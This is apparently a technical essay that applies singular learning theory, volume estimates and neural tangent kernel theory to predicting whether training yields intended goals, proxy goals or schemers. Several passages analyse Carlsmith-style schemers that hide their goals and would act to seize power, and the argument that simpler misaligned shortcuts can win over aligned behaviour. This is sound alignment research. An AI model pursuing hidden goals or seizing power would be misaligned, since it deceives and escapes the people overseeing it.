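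We have good reasons to expect a density ratio other than 1. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD with a suitable noise level would behave like a Bayesian sampler if its gradient noise were the same everywhere and equally strong in every direction. In practice the noise is stronger in steep directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size eventually keeps moving around an optimum, and that with suitable settings the distribution of its positions approximates the posterior. But engineers choose settings for good performance rather than to approximate the posterior, and sampling accurately around one optimum doesn't determine which optimum the network reaches.

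Steepness can have a large effect. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. With a broad prior, the Bayesian posterior is twice as wide in the flatter direction. Gradient descent without noise shrinks the initial spread by a factor of e^(−ht) after time t, where h is the curvature. At t = 2, the spread in the flatter direction is about 400 times that in the steeper one. The basin form of the hypothesis is compatible with this distortion as long as it stays within a region and doesn't change which region training reaches.

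In the two-parameter network, the distortion changes which function training finds. The single training example has input 0, which multiplies w, so gradient descent can change only b. Half of all starting points already have a negative b and fit the example. In the other half, training lowers b until the output becomes 0. If it stops there, with b barely below zero, the network copies its input whenever w is positive, which is half the time. Across all starting points, the odds are then 5 to 3 for "always 0" over "copy the input", compared with 3 to 1 based on volume. If training instead continues with a loss that rewards greater confidence, b keeps falling and nearly every network ends up computing "always 0", even though the volumes are the same.

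Volume could still help predict goals if the density ratio were not 1. Suppose the estimated volume for going right is four times the volume for pursuing the coin, but only 50 of 100 agents go right. The density ratio is then 1 to 4. If the designers give the coin its own input channel, and a new estimate finds equal volumes for the two goals, the old density ratio implies that about 20 of 100 agents would go right. This prediction would fail if the density ratio changed when the input changed, and nobody has yet measured how stable the ratio is.

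## Weighing accuracy against complexity with singular learning theory

Comparing volumes is enough when the competing solutions fit the data equally well. Often they don't, and then a theory of training has to weigh a difference in accuracy against a difference in volume. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, gives a formula for this trade-off. The formula describes Bayesian inference from n training examples, so applying it to SGD requires a further assumption.

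### Why counting parameters fails

The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between statistical models, charges a model the same price for each of its d parameters. It gives every model the score

n × (average loss) + (d/2) · log n

and prefers the lowest. Logarithms here are natural, and the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. For a network with a million parameters and the 60,000 MNIST digits, the second term alone is 5.5 million. Guessing every digit at random needs no parameters and scores 60,000 × log 10, or about 138,000. The criterion therefore prefers random guessing to a network that gets every digit right.

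The criterion assumes a regular model, in which different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small step in parameter space changes the predictions. Networks violate both conditions. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists many ways to change a network's parameters without changing its output. For example, one can swap two hidden units along with their connections. If the units are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, one can also double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. If a unit never activates on the training data, its outgoing weights can take any value. Statisticians call such a model singular. Its best parameter settings form valleys that can cross one another, and a parameter that only moves the network along a valley shouldn't count towards its complexity.

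### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure complexity by how fast the volume around a solution shrinks. Let w* be a parameter setting where the loss has a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As the tolerance ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

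The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the last factor disappears. A lower λ means more of the nearby parameters do almost as well.

Two tiny networks illustrate this. The first multiplies its input by a and then by b, so it computes f(x) = abx, and the target is f(x) = x. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, its squared error is (ab − 1)². This is below ε when b is within √ε/a of 1/a. For a between 1/2 and 2, the area of the low-loss strip is

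V(ε) = ∫ (2√ε/a) da = 2√ε · log 4 ≈ 2.8 · ε^(1/2)

so λ is 1/2. The second network computes ax₁ + bx₂ from two uncorrelated inputs, and the target is x₁ + x₂. Its error is (a − 1)² + (b − 1)², which is below ε inside a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. Both networks have two parameters, but the first can trade a against b without changing its function. If the tolerance becomes 100 times stricter, the low-loss area shrinks by a factor of 10 for the first network and 100 for the second.

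In a regular model λ is always d/2, which gives the criterion its second term. In a singular model λ is lower, sometimes much lower. For example, Lau and colleagues show that for the loss w₁²w₂⁴, V(ε) shrinks only as ε^(1/4). They also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution when an already small tolerance is halved.

### The free energy formula

The free energy of a region U of parameter space is the negative logarithm of its unnormalised posterior weight:

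F(U) = −log ∫_U e^(−n·L(w)) · φ(w) dw

Here φ is the prior density and L(w) is the average loss on the n training examples. A region with lower free energy is more probable, and the posterior odds of U against another region V are e^(F(V) − F(U)). For a region around a minimum w*, Watanabe's theory gives

F(U) ≈ n·L(w*) + λ · log n − (m − 1) · log log n + terms that do not grow with n

A rough argument explains the first two terms. A parameter setting whose loss is ε above the minimum has a posterior density lower by a factor of e^(−nε), so only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum keep much weight. Their volume, V(1/n), is proportional to n^(−λ). The region's weight is therefore about e^(−n·L(w*)) · n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives n·L(w*) + λ log n.

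The first term is the penalty for inaccuracy, which doubles when the amount of data doubles. The second is the penalty for complexity, which rises by only 2.3λ each time the amount of data increases tenfold. The third is usually small. The rest of the formula includes the constant c and the prior density around the solution, and people who apply the formula normally ignore both.

### How to estimate the LLC

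Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ from how much the loss rises when the parameters wander around the trained network:

1. Start at the trained parameters, w*.
2. Take a step that combines the gradient on a small batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and random noise. The pull keeps the walk local.
3. Repeat this many times, recording the loss.
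4. Compute λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*), where β = 1/log n.

The factor β weakens the influence of the data, so the walk explores more widely than it would under the true posterior. In an ordinary quadratic valley, each parameter raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), so d parameters give an estimate of d/2, which is the correct value. A direction along which the loss stays flat adds nothing. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so a walk that raises the loss by 0.001 on average gives an estimate of 72.

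Using small batches makes the method computationally feasible, but it removes the theoretical guarantee that the estimates are unbiased. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that the estimates agreed with those of a standard sampler on a network with two hidden layers of 20 units.

### When the preferred solution switches

Suppose that a proxy goal has a slightly higher loss than the intended goal and a lower λ. Write δL for the proxy's extra loss and δλ for the intended goal's extra complexity. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

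log odds of the proxy against the intended goal = δλ · log n − δL · n

The first term is larger when data are scarce and the second when they are plentiful. The odds are even at the critical sample size n*, where

n* / log n* = δλ / δL

If the proxy's loss is 0.10 higher and its λ is 100 lower, the right-hand side is 1,000 and n* is about 9,100. The switch is extremely sharp:

| Training examples | Complexity term | Accuracy term | Odds, proxy to intended goal |
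|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 690.8 | −100 | about 10^257 to 1 |
| 9,000 | 910.5 | −900 | 36,000 to 1 |
| 9,100 | 911.6 | −910 | 5 to 1 |
| 9,200 | 912.7 | −920 | 1 to 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 921.0 | −1,000 | 1 to 10^34 |

The terms omitted from the formula matter little here. If they favoured the proxy by a factor of 22,000 (10 in the log odds), the switch would come only about 110 examples later, whereas a 10% error in δλ would move it by about 1,000. A researcher who could measure δL and δλ to within about 10% could still clearly test the prediction, since agents trained on 5,000 examples should pursue the proxy and agents trained on 20,000 should not.

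### A simple misaligned solution against an accurate aligned one

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use this formula in their position paper *You Are What You Eat* to argue that perfectly specifying what developers want isn't enough. They imagine that developers specify aligned behaviour through a constitution and thousands of pages of further documents, and that only the aligned behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss. Following all those rules, exceptions and moral distinctions may take a complicated network. A shortcut that complies on most inputs would have a slightly higher loss but could have a much lower λ, and the posterior would then give it more weight until n passed the critical size. They add that compressing a trained model to run on a phone or a robot, which gives up accuracy to reduce complexity, could make the problem worse.

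The argument is valid for Bayesian inference, but its importance depends on the sizes of δL and δλ, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues don't estimate. It helps to rewrite the condition in terms of conflict cases, meaning training examples on which the shortcut and the aligned behaviour differ. If each one costs the shortcut one unit of loss and the two do equally well everywhere else, then δL · n is simply the number of conflict cases. The aligned behaviour wins once

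number of conflict cases > δλ · log n

With δλ = 100, this takes about 1,400 conflict cases in a million examples, or 2,800 in a trillion. A shortcut can therefore survive a very large training run only if conflict cases are extremely rare or the shortcut is far simpler. Both are possible for a proxy that differs from the intended goal only in rare situations. The calculation treats δλ as fixed, but adding conflict cases changes the data and can change λ.

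All this concerns the posterior, but engineers use SGD. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD doesn't necessarily find the parameters that are most probable under the posterior. To connect the two, they assume that the parameters SGD tends to reach after t steps resemble those the posterior favours at some sample size that grows with t. As evidence they cite Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers on a regression task and saw them approach a general solution with a low estimated LLC before moving to a memorising one with a higher LLC. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning and describes the link between the posterior's jumps and the stages of SGD training as conjectural. According to *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical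 Data* (2026), researchers now commonly treat the neighbourhoods that SGD passes through as if they were regions competing for posterior weight.

The analogy can fail in at least two ways. First, as n passes 9,100, the posterior can shift almost all its weight from one region to a distant one, whereas SGD has to move through the parameters in between and may get stuck. Second, where SGD ends up also depends on settings that don't appear in the free energy formula. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, and most of the runs brought the training loss close to zero. Runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum ended at lower estimated LLCs. This suggests that SGD favours simplicity in the theory's sense, but that how strongly it does so depends on the settings the engineer chooses.

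### Equal training loss

The scheming arguments concern models that do equally well in training, so there is no accuracy term. *Patterning* (2026) describes λ as the quantity that determines which algorithm the posterior favours among solutions with the same loss. With δL = 0, the leading terms give

odds of the simpler solution against the more complex one = n^δλ

If δλ is 2 and n is a million, the odds are 10^12 to 1. A difference of 1 gives a million to 1, and a difference of 0.1 gives 4 to 1. The theory would be decisive if researchers knew λ for a schemer and for a model with the intended goal to within about one unit. If the estimated difference were 2 and the true difference were anywhere between 1 and 3, the favored model would still be at least a million times as probable as the other.

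Measuring complexity by λ changes the odds in the arguments described earlier. Carlsmith's schemer saves fifty parameters. If the training data would otherwise have fully determined each of them, saving them lowers λ by 25. When n is a million, this multiplies the schemer's odds by 10^150, compared with 10^15 when counting programs. But if the schemer also uses 52 parameters for its extra reasoning, and the data fully determine those, its λ is higher by 1 overall and the odds are a million to 1 against it.

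The number of possible goals matters less. If schemers with different goals occupy separate regions of the same size, 2^100 such goals multiply the schemers' total weight by 2^100, however large n is. At a million examples, this factor would be canceled if the schemers' λ were higher by about five, and with more data a smaller difference would be enough. But if a schemer's goal can vary continuously without affecting its performance in training, the parameters that set the goal are free, and each free direction can lower λ by up to 1/2. Singular learning theory therefore supports a version of the counting argument only to the extent that schemers' goals are free in this sense. Many goals might be connected by flat valleys of the loss, or each might need its own careful adjustment of the rest of the network.

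When two solutions have equal loss, the terms that don't grow with n can determine which one is favored. Odds of 10^12 to 1 in favor of the simpler solution correspond to log odds of only 27.6. Suppose that, for each of a hundred parameters, the prior density is 30% lower at the simpler solution's value than at its rival's. This lowers the simpler solution's log odds by about 36, which is enough to reverse the prediction. A "constant" of this size would not be surprising in a network with billions of parameters.

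The two-parameter network from the discussion of volume is an extreme case. Its only training example, that input 0 should give output 0, does not constrain w, so "always 0" and "copy the input" both have zero loss over an area of parameter space. Since the volume with low loss does not shrink as the tolerance falls, λ is 0 for both functions. The theory's leading terms therefore give even odds, but the correct odds are 3 to 1, entirely because of the prior.

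The example also shows that λ depends only on the training distribution. A parameter that affects behaviour only in situations absent from training adds nothing to λ, so a schemer's plans for a takeover don't increase λ unless they also affect what it does in training. For the same reason, a single flat valley can contain both schemers and honest models. They would then have the same LLC at most points, and separating them would require another rule for classifying networks.

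Researchers can test the equal-loss formula without measuring λ very accurately by repeating training with different seeds. With a million examples, and ignoring the constant terms, the formula implies that two goals can each appear in more than 1% of runs only if their values of λ differ by less than a third of a unit. If 70 of 100 agents learn one goal and 30 learn the other, but estimates of λ for the two goals reliably differ by 5, then either SGD does not follow the posterior or the constant terms are large.

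### The precision of current estimates

Researchers can check an estimate of λ against the true value only where mathematicians have calculated it. For large networks, that mainly means deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. Hitchcock and Hoogland used them to test five sampling methods on networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Every method gave accurate averages at some step size, but many runs of the original method failed numerically at the step sizes where its average was accurate. Methods that adapt the step size to each parameter were more reliable and better at ranking networks by λ. In smaller networks, the adaptive methods systematically overestimated λ at typical solutions but not at the most degenerate ones, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

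An estimate of λ with a small relative error can still be off by far more than one unit. For a deep linear network that is 1,000 units wide and has a target matrix of rank 250, the exact formula gives a λ of more than 350,000. A 1% error is then more than 3,500 units, which changes the odds by over 20,000 orders of magnitude at a million examples. Comparing two similar networks would cancel some of the error, but it may not all cancel, because the bias differs between kinds of solution.

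Estimates for ordinary networks are harder to trust because no one knows the true values. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) obtained values in the hundreds for language models with millions to billions of parameters, which they describe as unrealistic. Their estimates changed with β and were unstable at the value of β that theory recommends. They therefore compare estimates only between different points in a single model's training, using the same settings throughout. Comparing two trained models with different goals would go beyond this.

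More computing reduces the estimator's bias only slowly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/log(nβ), so halving it means squaring nβ, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. A larger nβ also makes the walk move less, which makes the estimates noisier. The paper recommends measuring at several values of β and extrapolating. Estimates can also come out negative, which is impossible for λ itself. As *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) explains, this happens when training stopped short of a minimum and the walk finds parameters with a lower loss. Scherlis and Belrose's direct volume estimates avoid this because they work away from minima, but they have the precision problems described earlier.

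On present evidence, estimates of λ can often rank networks that differ a lot, and can sometimes track how one network changes. For a network of realistic size, though, they are far from accurate to within one unit, which is about the precision that scheming arguments require if the two models being compared are similar.

### Low λ and short descriptions

A goal with a short description doesn't necessarily have a low λ, so description length can't replace measuring λ. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, by Joar Skalse, explains why. A learner's inductive bias depends on its prior and its parameter-function map, and the theory's main theorems hold for almost any choice of the two. They therefore can't explain why neural networks, in particular, generalise from limited data. Skalse thinks neural networks generalise because their parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions,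 a bias that Valle Pérez and Mingard studied. He also thinks that once one assumes this bias, singular learning theory is no longer needed.

Skalse illustrates the criticism with a machine that learns polynomials. Each coefficient is a product of parameters, from one parameter for the constant term up to five for x⁴. Skalse claims that x⁴ has a lower LLC than the constant function 1, although the constant is intuitively simpler. I don't think this example works, because if the data determine all five coefficients, each contributes 1/2 to λ, so both functions have a λ of 5/2.

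A simpler model, f(x) = (1 + θ³)x with one parameter θ, does show this. At θ = 0 it computes f(x) = x, and the squared error relative to that function is proportional to θ⁶, so λ is 1/6. At θ = −1 it computes the zero function, and the squared error near that point is approximately proportional to (θ + 1)², so λ is 1/2. By this measure the zero function is more complex than f(x) = x, although almost nobody would describe the two functions that way.

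Daniel Murfet, one of the main researchers applying the theory to deep learning, largely accepted the criticism in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He replied that λ measures how much more information it takes to refine a nearly correct parameter setting within a particular model, and was never meant to measure a function's complexity. He agreed that the theory doesn't yet explain why networks do well on natural data, and saw its value in explaining sudden changes during training. Another participant thought that such counterexamples were pathological and that λ and description length are correlated in practice. Skalse believes this too, but considers it an additional assumption about neural networks.

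Urdshals and colleagues show that λ is a kind of description length, in a language that the architecture defines. They imagine a sender transmitting the training data to a receiver who has the same architecture. The sender first transmits a network, using shorter codes for networks that occupy more of parameter space, and then the data, using a code based on that network's predictions. With a suitable code, the message is about λ · log₂ n bits longer than the ideal one. For a million examples, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits. A difference of 2 in λ therefore adds about 40 bits, a factor of 2^40, which matches the odds of about 10^12 calculated above.

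Since the architecture defines this language, we can't judge the length of a goal's description by how easily people can state the goal. "Maximise hydrogen" is short in English, but its length in the architecture's language depends on how precisely the training data constrain the parameters of a network with that goal.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of values a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98. This is useful independent support for the estimates, though weaker than the R² suggests. Both quantities rise during training, so some correlation was likely anyway, and the researchers left some checkpoints out of the fits. Their derivation also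 predicts that the logarithm of the number of values, not the number itself, rises linearly with the LLC. To support predictions about goals, a similar test would have to compare models with the same loss but different learned solutions.

### Whether real networks are near the limit

The free energy formula becomes exact for a fixed network as the number of examples, n, goes to infinity. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that real networks are far from this limit. In the worst case, the number of examples needed for the formula to be accurate grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

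Vaintrob also points out that exact singularities are fragile. For example, a one-parameter model with loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4, but adding 0.000001 · w² changes λ to 1/2. The volume still shrinks as ε^(1/4) for tolerances well above 10^(−12), and the exponent becomes 1/2 only below that, where the added term dominates. A learner with fewer than about a trillion examples therefore behaves as if λ were still 1/4. Such small imperfections are very common in real data and architectures, although they do not remove exact symmetries such as the ReLU rescaling. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports a similar dependence on scale. At the smallest radius it examined, an ordinary quadratic approximation reproduced the LLC estimates to within 1.2%.

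Vaintrob gives two cases in which the formula fails even for Bayesian learning. The first is networks that learn modular addition. Another theory, taken from physics, correctly predicts their free energy, and the result depends on how the weights of many neurons are distributed rather than on any one singular point. The second is approximating a weight matrix by the product of two smaller matrices. The formula needs a clear gap between the matrix's important components and those that are exactly zero, but in real networks the components shrink gradually, so the formula gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

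Vaintrob still values the experiments. The estimator measures how the average loss responds to a change in β, which is informative about a network whether or not the formula holds. This suggests a better way to compare two goals than multiplying an estimated λ by log n. For any region U,

F(U) = −log(prior probability of U) + ∫₀¹ (average of n·L(w) within U at β) dβ

This identity is exact at every n and includes the prior and all the constant terms. A researcher would run the sampler at a series of values of β from 0 to 1, first confined to networks with one goal and then to networks with the other. The difference between the two free energies gives the log odds. The sampler would have to explore each region thoroughly, which is hardest near β = 0, where the region may be very large and the data have little influence on the sampler. To tell odds of 4 to 1 from even odds, the difference in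 free energy would have to be accurate to about 1.

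## Predicting generalisation with the neural tangent kernel

Volumes and free energies describe a Bayesian learner, so applying them to SGD takes an extra assumption. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is derived from gradient descent. For a very wide network with suitably scaled parameters, it gives the output at any point in training for any input, including those on which two goals conflict.

### What the kernel measures

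Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined the kernel of a network with one output as

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

Each gradient lists how the output on one input responds to each parameter, so the kernel is large when the same parameters affect both outputs in the same way. Suppose gradient descent takes a small step on a training input x′ with correct answer y′, using half the squared error as the loss. The output on any other input x then changes by about

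η · k(x, x′) · (y′ − f(x′))

If η is 0.1, the kernel is 0.5 and the error on x′ is 2, the output on x rises by 0.1.

The kernel normally changes during training, because the gradients depend on the parameters. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant as the width goes to infinity. A toy network with n hidden units shows why:

f(x) = (1/√n) · (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) · x

If the parameters start at random values of typical size 1, the kernel is close to 2xx′ for large n. To raise the output on x = 1 by 1, gradient descent has to move each parameter by only about 0.5/√n, because all the units contribute. With 10,000 units that is 0.005. The output has changed a lot, but each unit works almost exactly as it did before. The network therefore stays close to the approximation

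f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting point. This is a linear model whose features are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), and training changes how much weight each feature gets but not the features themselves. The model is linear only in its parameters, so the features can still be complicated functions of x.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues checked this on networks of finite width n in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019). They trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for about 131,000 steps, and the relative change in the kernel shrank almost in proportion to 1/n. The linear approximation also closely matched some practical architectures, including a wide residual network.

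### The output after training

For squared error, a linear model has an exact solution. Once training has converged, the output on a new input x is

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X) · K⁻¹ · (Y − f₀(X))

X stands for the training inputs, Y for their correct answers, K for the table of kernel values for every pair of training inputs, and f₀ for the network's output before training. Using this formula doesn't require training the network.

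The kernel also determines what the network learns first. An eigenfunction φ is a pattern of outputs that the kernel rescales without changing its shape:

average over training inputs x′ of k(x, x′) · φ(x′) = μ · φ(x)

The number μ is its eigenvalue. If we write the network's initial error as a sum of eigenfunctions, training for time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) multiplies each term by its own e^(−μt). For a batch of 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenfunction is almost constant, so the network corrects its average output about 40 times as fast as it learns the next pattern. They also trained networks on a target that differed from the starting function only by the second eigenfunction. The theory predicts a straight path to that target, and wider networks followed it more closely.

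Even in this limit, gradient descent does not generally sample from a Bayesian posterior. Lee and colleagues show that it does so if only the last layer is trained, which is the case the neural network Gaussian process describes. When all layers are trained, the distribution of trained functions is usually not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

### Two cues that always agree in training

Suppose that an agent should walk to the side where a coin is, and that in training an arrow on the wall always points to the same side. The intended cue s is +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The proxy cue p does the same for the arrow. The model has two fixed features, with strengths 1 and 0.8:

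f = w₁ · s + w₂ · 0.8 · p

The model goes right if its output f is positive. It is trained to output +1 when both cues indicate right and −1 when both indicate left. Its kernel is ss′ + 0.64pp′.

When the coin is on the right and the arrow points left, the kernel between this input and a training input with both cues on the right is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The kernel of that training input with itself is 1.64. If the weights start at zero, the formula gives an output of 0.36/1.64, or about +0.22. The agent therefore goes to the coin, but its output is less than a quarter of the +1 it learned to give when the cues agree.

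The same number follows from the weights. Many pairs of weights fit the training data, and gradient descent from zero finds the pair with the smallest norm. With these weights, the size of each cue's contribution to the output is proportional to its squared strength, which gives 1/1.64 = 0.61 for the coin and 0.64/1.64 = 0.39 for the arrow. When the cues conflict, the output is 0.61 − 0.39 = +0.22. If the arrow had a strength of 1.25 instead, the output would be −0.22 and the agent would follow the arrow.

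The starting weights are random, and training never corrects the part of the starting function that shows up only when the cues conflict, so the predicted output on the conflict input varies across seeds. If each starting weight has a standard deviation of 0.2, that output has a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.25 across seeds, so about 19% of agents should follow the arrow. If the standard deviation of the starting weights is 1, the share rises to 43%.

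The example also shows how fixed features change a counting argument. If 1,024 weak proxies, each with a strength of 1/32, replace the arrow, their squared strengths add up to 1, so together they get half the credit. If one of them conflicts with the coin, the output is still 0.999, but if all of them conflict with it at once, the output is zero, and a few more proxies would make it negative. Training has produced a weighted sum of the features instead of selecting one goal from a list, so the number of proxies matters only to the extent that they push the output in the same direction. Carlsmith's schemers have different final goals but would act alike at a real opportunity to seize power. If a network had fixed features for such goals, their credit would add up there, but nobody has shown that any network has them.

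### Cues that sometimes conflict

Now give both cues a strength of 1, and let them conflict in a share ε of the training data, with the correct answer always following the coin. The eigenfunctions are s + p, which is zero whenever the cues conflict, and s − p, which is zero whenever they agree. Their eigenvalues are 2(1 − ε) and 2ε. If the weights start at zero, the output in the correct direction is

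- 1 − exp(−2(1 − ε)t) when the cues agree
- 1 − exp(−2εt) when they conflict

With ε = 0.02, the time constants are about 0.5 and 25:

| Time t | Output when the cues agree | Output when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

At t = 5, the average squared error has fallen from 1 to 0.013, so training looks nearly finished, but the agent has barely begun to learn what to do when the cues conflict. Doubling the share of cases where they conflict would halve the time it takes to learn this.

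A stronger proxy makes the agent change its behaviour partway through training. If the arrow has a strength of 2, the output on conflict inputs falls to about −0.5 by t = 1, so the agent follows the arrow. The output then rises and crosses zero at about t = 7.4, when the agent switches to the coin. With half as many conflicts, the switch should come about twice as late. A researcher who measured the strengths beforehand could test both predictions.

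### How closely kernel theory has matched measured error

Real kernels have many eigenfunctions, and real data sets are finite. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average error on new data from the kernel's eigenvalues, the number of examples, and how the target function divides among the eigenfunctions. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, put the theory in a simpler form. The share of an eigenfunction that the trained model recovers, on average, is its learnability:

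learnability = μ ÷ (μ + κ)

κ is the same for all eigenfunctions and falls as the data set grows. Without regularisation, the learnabilities add up to exactly the number of training examples, so eigenfunctions compete for a fixed budget. Suppose that the coin-and-arrow agent has many other features, and that κ is 0.04. With 2% conflicts, the learnability is 0.98 for the part where the cues agree and 0.5 for the part where they conflict. The average output on conflict inputs would then be 0.5, even after unlimited training on that data set.

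Canatar and colleagues tested their formula on kernel regression rather than trained networks, using the kernel of a two-layer network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The predicted error closely followed the measured error. The eigenvalues were similar for both tasks, but the 0-or-1 task took fewer examples to learn because it depended more on the leading eigenfunctions. Simon and colleagues also trained real networks with four hidden layers of 500 units, on artificial problems and on pairs of image classes, and found good agreement between predicted and measured results. In one experiment the agreement held even with a width of only 20 units.

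The theory also predicted that if a target has a small eigenvalue, the first few examples make the error on new data worse, because the model fits them with a function that is easier to learn. It predicted too that some functions with very short descriptions are almost impossible to learn, such as whether an odd number of 21 switches are on. Simon and colleagues' bound implies that a fully connected network in the kernel regime needs at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs, to get its mean squared error on this function down to 0.25.

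Both formulas assume that the test inputs resemble the training inputs, but in a conflict test they don't. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) extends the theory to test data from a different distribution. Simon and colleagues suggested, as a toy problem for AI safety, using their tools to study whether a kernel method learns a desired function or an undesirable but "simpler" one.

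### Shortcuts in trained networks

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied similar pairs of cues in larger networks in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated data with a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often but had a larger effect on the input. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its effect was 64 times as large, nonlinear networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, and this excess reliance was greater in deeper networks.

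Linear networks showed little of this bias, which is consistent with the coin-and-arrow example. In that example, a cue's strength determined the final answer only when the data never separated the cues. When the data did separate them, a linear model eventually learned the right answer, and strength affected only how long it took. Hermann and colleagues' cues often disagreed, so a linear model could find the best weighting. Their kernel analysis implies that the bias towards the stronger cue remains in wide two-layer ReLU networks, though the proof relies on an approximate kernel and on data with little spread.

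Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, turn the idea into a score for real data sets. Let g be the list of labels that a cue would assign to a sample of inputs. The cue's availability is

A = gᵀKg ÷ (‖g‖² · ‖K‖)

Availability is high when the labels line up with eigenfunctions that have large eigenvalues. In the Waterbirds data set, 95% of the training pictures of waterbirds have water in the background. When availability was measured on 500 training images with ResNet-18, a pretrained image network, the shortcut labels (the type of background) scored higher than the true labels (the type of bird). The same was true of pictures of faces that the network had to sort by hair colour.

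However, Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by looking at what the network had learned, so the result is an explanation after the fact. To make a prediction, a researcher would write down several candidate goals, label each input with the action each goal calls for, and rank the goals by availability before training. The sample would have to include inputs on which the goals call for different actions, since two goals that call for the same action on every sampled input get the same score.

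### Fixed and learned features

All these kernel calculations take the features as given. In the coin-and-arrow example, the agent already had a feature for the coin, and training only set its weight. A network that starts from random parameters has no concept of a coin, let alone of what its designers want, and has to form these concepts during training. The theory cannot describe how they form, because the network's internal representations barely change in the limit where the kernel is constant.

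People call this the lazy regime. In the rich regime, training changes the features. The scale of the output can determine which regime a network is in, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The toy network above divides its output by √n. If it divided by n instead, its parameters would have to move much further to produce the same change in output, and its features would change even at infinite width.

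The paper illustrates this with a network of 200 hidden units trained to imitate a network of three hidden units. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights hardly moved, although the loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions that the three units used. Theorists have proved that networks that learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods on some tasks like this one, in which the answer depends on a few hidden directions in the data.

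Kernel theory is therefore often too pessimistic about how much data a network needs. It could also rank two goals wrongly. A proxy that is stronger at the start of training may lose to an intended cue whose feature grows faster, or its lead may increase. (The same two cues behave differently once their strengths can change, as models of the course of training show.)

### When fine-tuning is close enough to linear

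Fine-tuning is a more promising application because a pretrained model already has useful features. Researchers replace the infinite-width kernel with one computed from the pretrained model's gradients. If fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly, the features stay roughly fixed. This resembles Carlsmith's picture of a schemer that only has to turn an existing concept into a goal, but in the kernel account a concept's advantage depends on its squared strength in the kernel rather than the length of its label.

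*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested the approximation on 14 language tasks. When the input included a meaningful prompt, such as a sentence with a blank to fill in, fine-tuning often behaved as the kernel predicted, but on some tasks it did not. The experiments used only one model and covered only classification from a few examples. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable for networks that include pretrained transformer decoders, if the networks are wide enough. The proof doesn't establish that any particular language model is wide enough.

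In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) keep fine-tuning close to linear by penalising movement away from the pretrained parameters. Their bound on the difference between the real model and its linear approximation grows with the model's initial error and the length of the run. The bound is therefore smallest for short fine-tuning on a task that the model can nearly do already.

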